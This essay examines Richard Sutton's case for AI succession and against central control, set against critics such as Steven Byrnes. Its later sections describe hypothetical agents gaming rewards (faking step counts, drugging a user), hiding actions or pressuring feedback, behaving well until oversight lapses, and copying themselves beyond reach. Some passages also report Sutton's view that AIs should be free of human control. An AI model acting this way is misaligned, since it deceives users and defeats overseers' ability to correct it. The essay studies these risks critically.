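Three months earlier, in a lecture at the National University of Singapore on June 6, 2025, he had sounded much more certain. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he believes developing superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In a keynote at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference, he again said that such agents will be good for the world, according to a summary by the blogger galtay.

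Taken literally, the two positions conflict, because an unalloyed good has nothing bad in it. They are easier to reconcile if Sutton was making a forecast in Singapore and listing possibilities for Patel, since someone can expect a good outcome and still admit that a bad one is possible. Even so, "unalloyed" is too strong. In the Singapore lecture he also spoke of the dangers of AI, which he blamed on people, and said he wanted a world where AIs would find it natural to cooperate. If a good outcome depends on people building such a world, it isn't guaranteed, because they could fail.

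His second limit is harder to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. Sutton told Patel that "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. But a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and if enough people refused succession, it would not happen.

One way to resolve this is to separate what each person does from what a whole population does. In 1900 a demographer could have predicted that cities would grow without identifying any family that had to move. Succession by augmentation might happen in a similar way, with some people adding AI to their abilities and others choosing not to. Political power is different, because an AI that runs a country also rules the people who voted against it. Competition can also put pressure on people who refuse, so a long series of free choices could lead society to a result that hardly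 anyone chose. A worker may be free to turn down an implant, for example, and still lose the job to someone who accepted one.

For succession to be voluntary in a stronger sense, people would need a right to refuse it, and someone would have to enforce that right against agents more capable than humans. This would require agreement on how the world should be run, and Sutton's argument for inevitability starts from the claim that no such agreement exists. If he is right, he has little reason to expect succession to be voluntary, but if people can reach that agreement, succession looks less inevitable.

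### Control and experience

Critics call the view that AIs should take over from humanity "successionism", and some divide it into two kinds. Control successionism holds that human judgment should no longer steer the future. In its mild forms, AIs would run some institutions because they might be harder to corrupt than people, and in its extreme form they would even make people's decisions about their own lives for them. Experiential successionism concerns whose experiences give the world value, and holds that a universe containing only AIs could be as good as a human one, or better.

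Sutton is a fairly moderate control successionist. He wants beings more intelligent than humans to be free of human control, and he denies that one species should direct the future, but he also wants people to run their own lives and consent to change. It is much less clear that he is an experiential successionist. The reasons he gave Patel concern intelligence, design and power, and none depends on whether AIs feel anything. The lines about bowing out come closest to experiential successionism, but they are probably Moravec's. Leaving out experience matters because, if AIs have none, a universe without people would be full of achievements that nobody enjoyed.

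The main objection to both kinds is that they detach value from the human lives in which people find it. Critics give the example of someone who loves forests and lists what is good about them, such as the greenness and the birds. An enthusiast then offers plastic trees and drones that have more of everything on the list. The offer is absurd because the list never captured what the person loved. People can't define love or happiness any better, so they should be wary of any successor said to offer more of some abstract quality.

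Defenders answer that a plastic forest is just a bad forest. A better one might have enormous trees, more animals and no mosquitoes, and many people who love forests would be delighted with it. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects every possible successor, but defenders who make it concede something to the critics, because people who love forests still judge which forest is better.

A second reply is that "we" will not be around in either case. Humans living 10,000 years from now may be as strange to us as AIs would be, so it isn't obvious why we should prefer them. This may persuade someone who thinks only about the distant future. It is weaker if succession comes within decades, because many people alive today would then lose power.

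Some critics claim a right to defend their own kind without justifying it objectively. Defenders of succession point out that AI developers and the AIs themselves could claim the same right, in which case the strongest would win. The critics would do better to rely on a principle that protects everyone, such as a rule against taking away people's power over their own lives without their consent. An AI with experiences of its own would also have a claim under that rule. Defenders are right that permanent human control might cause enormous suffering if AIs have such experiences, but this is a reason to share the future with them rather than give it up to them.

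### Why such views spread

In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, the journalist Laura Spinney (2026) recounts an AI researcher's story about a recent dinner in Silicon Valley. The host marvelled to the guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to have children biologically, because people could now upload their minds. Nobody can upload a mind, but the story suggests that ideas close to Moravec's have an audience among people who build AI.

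Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation of why such views spread in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that working on AI, or even following its progress, is painful for people who believe it may end in disaster. Ideas that relieve this discomfort spread more easily, whether or not they are true. An ideology can relieve it by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton's case has all three elements, since he thinks humanity's record is poor, calls for courage and pride, and says that nobody can prevent succession.

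*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* models what such beliefs do to people who might otherwise resist. Each member of a movement against AI replacement decides whether to pay a cost c to help unite it. Unity raises the chance of winning by Δq, and a win brings the member a benefit b in every later period, which the member discounts at a rate r. Joining is worthwhile if

b · Δq / (eʳ − 1) > c

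With b = 1, r = 0.05 and Δq = 0.1, the left side is about 1.95, so the member will accept any cost below that. A "defeatist" thinks the AI side will almost certainly win and puts Δq at, say, 0.001, which lowers the figure to about 0.02. A "collaborationist" expects to gain from AI's victory, so b is negative and they will not accept any cost. The paper places Sutton's statements under both headings but acknowledges that such remarks do not prove any intent to divide people.

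The model shows how a belief in inevitability can help make itself true. It cannot show that the belief is false, because a person who puts Δq near zero is mistaken only if resistance would help. Kulveit's explanation has the same limitation, because people often believe true things for bad reasons. A critic of AI could just as easily have a psychological motive, such as a wish to feel important or a fear of losing a job. To refute Sutton, someone has to show that his premises are false or that his conclusion does not follow.

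If successionism would appeal to AI developers whether or not it were true, its popularity among them is poor evidence for it. This matters less for Sutton, who has never based his case on how many people agree and told Patel that he is content to be out of step with his field for decades. But he has spent his career trying to build the minds he wants people to welcome, so he has the same motive as other developers to see succession as good.

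## Why Sutton rejects AI doom and central control

Sutton distrusts most proposals for tight safeguards on the way to succession, though someone could welcome succession and still want them. In the abstract of his Los Angeles talk, he writes that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that both should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which agents with different goals choose to work together and no central authority sets a common purpose.

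### The parallel with human politics

Sutton explained this view in his Singapore lecture of June 2025, where he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that fear divides parties who could coexist peacefully. NUS News quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He worried that the central authorities would abuse their power and become authoritarian, or slow everyone down with "sclerotic friction". He argued that people who grow up where cooperation doesn't benefit them will not cooperate, and he expects the same of AIs. He therefore said that "we ought to change the world in which they live" rather than change the AIs.

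At the Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton had applied the parallel to the AIs themselves. He thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. People with different goals live together without agreeing on everything, and he saw no reason why AIs with their own goals could not join them. Some AIs would then be more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Rifat reports that Sutton considered it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

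The charge of slavery is serious if AIs have experiences. A slave has a life of his own that the master takes from him, and an AI without experiences may have nothing comparable to lose. The exception for cars is hard to limit to cars. A car should presumably remain a tool because lives depend on its doing what people want, but more lives would depend on an AI that ran a power grid. Rifat's account gives no test for deciding when an AI should stop being a tool.

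Human citizens also live under laws enforced by courts and police, and strangers can trade safely partly because a state will punish theft. The parallel therefore supports some limited authority over AIs. Sutton's ideal allows this, since he told the Singapore audience that authority should be spread across various levels. Product liability, outside audits and a company's tests of its own models could all fit this ideal. His argument is stronger against a single body with power over all AI development, and the 2026 proposals to pace AI would need at least some enforcement that reached every leading laboratory.

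In August 2024, Sutton discussed these questions with Daniel Faggella on the podcast The Trajectory, in an episode titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The title fits his later remark to Patel that most people have no influence over nation states or atom bombs. No person or committee steers humanity, but governments and companies have so far needed people, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. This gives humans some collective control, which succession to AIs could end.

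### Openness

Sutton applies the same political views to research. The Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 2023, gives away its results, which he said in Singapore "no country can dominate and control". In July 2026 he told 金 that openness also lowers the risk of misuse.

The effect of openness depends on what researchers publish. Reporting a security flaw helps those who can repair it, while publishing a working method of attack helps criminals until the repair is ready. Openness also spreads knowledge further than power. Sutton told 金 that frontier research needs enormous resources, which is why he wanted a for-profit company alongside the institute. A free paper on how to build a superintelligence would most help the few organizations that could afford the computers.

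He also accepts some limits on sharing. He said that some core technology needs short-term patent protection so that sales can pay for further research. A patent is a mild restriction, since it discloses an invention while limiting who may use it. He added that no technical secret can be kept forever.

### The motives of those who warn

Sutton told BetaKit in March 2025 that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown." He most feared that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that colleagues were helping to demonize their field. He did see a danger in people believing false answers from chatbots, which he attributed to gullibility. He also saw danger in military AI and would not work on it because he thought nobody should be "eager to make force-projecting AI".

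In a speech in Shanghai that September, he went further and said that fear of AI was "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the newspaper China Daily. Others have accused AI companies in particular of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) answers such "cynical commentators" with evidence about who is warning about AI and when they started. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. In 2013, Dario Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he had no job in technology.

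Alexander also cites a 2024 survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. By his account, most were academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a slightly lower share for the previous round, in 2023, when between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

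In the 2023 round, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the median risk of something like extinction was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, so the results could overrepresent worried researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that this distorted the result much: the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little thought produced the same 5 percent median. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

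Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear. It leaves open a weaker version of Sutton's claim, that some companies repeat a sincere warning more loudly when it suits them. Sutton has a financial interest too. He now runs a for-profit AI company, Oak Lab, and was raising money for it in July 2026, so he would lose if governments restricted the field. This doesn't show that he is insincere, since he held these views long before he founded the company. A financial interest also doesn't make either side's claims wrong.

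### Cooperation between unequal parties

The main weakness in the parallel with people is that human cooperation depends on conditions that superintelligence may remove. People are roughly equal in power, since even a strong man has to sleep and weaker neighbors can overcome him together. They also need similar things, such as food, clean air and company, and they need one another's work. In 1751 David Hume illustrated the importance of such conditions by imagining rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He concluded that our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently but that justice would not restrain us.

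Whether a purely selfish party prefers trade to attack depends on its relative power. Suppose two parties live off resources that yield 10 units a year. If they trade, both become more productive and each ends up with 6. If one attacks, the winner keeps all 10 and the loser gets nothing. Between equals, an attacker has an even chance of winning and can expect only 5, so it prefers to trade. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of winning passes 60 percent. At 95 percent, the stronger party can expect 9.5 from attacking and only 6 from trading, even though trade still benefits both sides.

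Sutton could answer that there will be many superintelligences, roughly equal to one another, and that they will need rules against theft to protect themselves. Those rules might protect people too, but they might equally well protect only the parties strong enough to insist on them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of the Europeans who came to the Americas. They could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but they broke their treaties with them and gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

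In the Toronto discussion, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He thought talk of AI risk relied too much on seeing intelligence as dominance. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

Agüera y Arcas is right that conquerors did not owe their victories to being born cleverer than their victims, so human history contains no test of what happens when one side is far more intelligent. The closest comparison is between humans and other species, and people have wiped out many of those, including the great auk and the moa, usually because they wanted food or land and did not care enough about the animals. A superintelligence could harm people in the same way without any wish to dominate them.

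But power doesn't always lead to harm. Byrnes notes that working-age adults could kill their pets and frail parents and take their belongings, but don't want to because they like having them around. If AIs cared about people in this way, unequal power would matter much less. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone knows how to build an AI that cares.

### Rewards from the world

Sutton gave part of an answer in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 book chapter he wrote with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. But language models often get their rewards from human experts who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because an agent can't discover strategies that its judges underrate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which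 measure consequences in the world. An AI teaching assistant could learn from a student's exam results, and a cooking assistant from whether the user enjoyed the cake.

An agent that pursued a single such measure would be hard to direct, so they add a second level. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and combines many measurements into one reward that suits the user's goal. The network then adjusts how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback can guide a great deal of independent learning.

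Their example is a user who asks an agent to "improve my fitness". The reward might depend on resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. To see how the two levels interact, suppose that each day's reward is

r = 0.1(70 − H) + 0.5S + 0.2N

where H is resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is hours of sleep and N is thousands of steps. A day with a heart rate of 68, seven hours of sleep and 6,000 steps earns 0.2 + 3.5 + 1.2 = 4.9. If the agent persuades the user to get up an hour earlier and walk 12,000 steps, the reward rises to 5.6, so the agent learns to do that. The user complains of exhaustion. The upper level responds by cutting the weight on steps from 0.2 to 0.05, and now the gentler day earns 4.0 and the harder one 3.8. The agent goes back to letting the user sleep.

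Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. Agents that work alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect misuse and job losses. Against these they set three benefits:

- An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and can alter its behavior when it notices that people are distressed.
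- People can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent is making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources.
- Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement.

They grant that none of this guarantees perfect alignment and that more research is needed. The third benefit is limited because, although drug trials take years, much research on AI itself needs only computers.

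The chapter also fits poorly with Sutton's remarks in Singapore two months later. A reward that changes whenever people are unhappy changes the AI, and an agent that users can steer toward their own goals is closer to a tool than a citizen. The proposal does fit his dislike of central control, because each user would direct a separate agent.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes shares Sutton's expectation that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning more than from language models, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss. His first objection is that grounded rewards are prone to specification gaming, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The fitness agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter recorded 40,000 steps, the adjusted formula would give a reward of 5.7 for a day of ordinary sleep and no exercise, compared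 with 4.0 for actually walking. Setting the weight on steps to zero would prevent this, but the agent could then raise the sleep score by drugging the user.

Silver and Sutton's second level is supposed to catch such behavior, because the user would object. But the user's feedback is also a measurement that the agent can influence. A capable agent might hide what it had done or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes compares the range of possible rewards to a snake pit, because a clever system for choosing among rewards doesn't help if every one leads to dangerous behavior.

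A second problem arises even if the reward is right. An agent plans using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong in situations the agent has never met. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would favor, because they have come to value other things more. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a designer who had written that reward system would see that the person no longer pursued the intended goal. Continual learning would correct many such errors, since the agent updates its estimate after seeing what happens, but the correction would come too late if the agent's first mistake was to send a copy of itself beyond its owner's reach.

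When an agent is faulty today, engineers switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to interfere with its goal could prepare for that, for instance by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. Early warning signs might not help, because programmers would train away the visible misbehavior and believe they had solved the problem.

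Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton's proposal is missing something like human social instincts. Most people find it rewarding in itself to be kind and to fit in, so they usually behave decently even when they could profit by cheating. Nobody knows how the brain produces those rewards, and nothing in the proposal would reproduce them. Language models get some of the same tendencies by imitating human writing, and Byrnes considered their apparent niceness in 2025 real but limited evidence in their favor. On this view, the human data Sutton wants to leave behind has been helping to keep AI safe.

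One reader of Byrnes's post objected that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable AI, since an agent that cheats on its tasks is not much use. If so, the commercial incentive to make AI work would also produce many of the tools for making it safe. Byrnes agreed that companies could train current models out of flagrant lying, because a detected lie is as easy to penalize as a wrong answer in mathematics. But this works only for cheating that people can detect. Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning must produce a single-minded schemer. It might instead produce a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to in people, who often turn down easy pleasures for things they care about. This is possible, but designers would still need to know how to produce the right habits.

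Byrnes is more certain than his argument allows. He says that without new techniques one could be "all-but-certain" that a seemingly kind agent of this type was only pretending. His examples show that particular rewards have loopholes, and he puts the burden of proof on critics by challenging them to write down a reward he can't exploit. Neither establishes that every agent trained this way would find the loopholes and turn on its users, and he thinks a solution probably exists. His stronger point is that nobody has one yet, and that Silver and Sutton's sketch is too vague to count as one.

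Byrnes also rejects the way Sutton frames the choice. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs were really threatening us when "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that the chapter contains many predictions about future AIs based on reasoning about their algorithms, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, a rush to superintelligence or a permanent world dictatorship that forbids it. Byrnes says developers could also try to solve the technical problem first, which doesn't require a dictatorship. Sutton denies that he is arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes believes him.

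### Evidence from current systems

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning is a forecast, and the incidents that AI companies have disclosed involved language models, so neither directly tests Byrnes's prediction about agents that learn mostly from experience. Byrnes did see an early sign of it in 2025, when callous behavior in language models was still limited but increasing as developers used more reinforcement learning to improve performance. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the agents Sutton hopes to build would probably behave worse, because they would learn almost everything that way.
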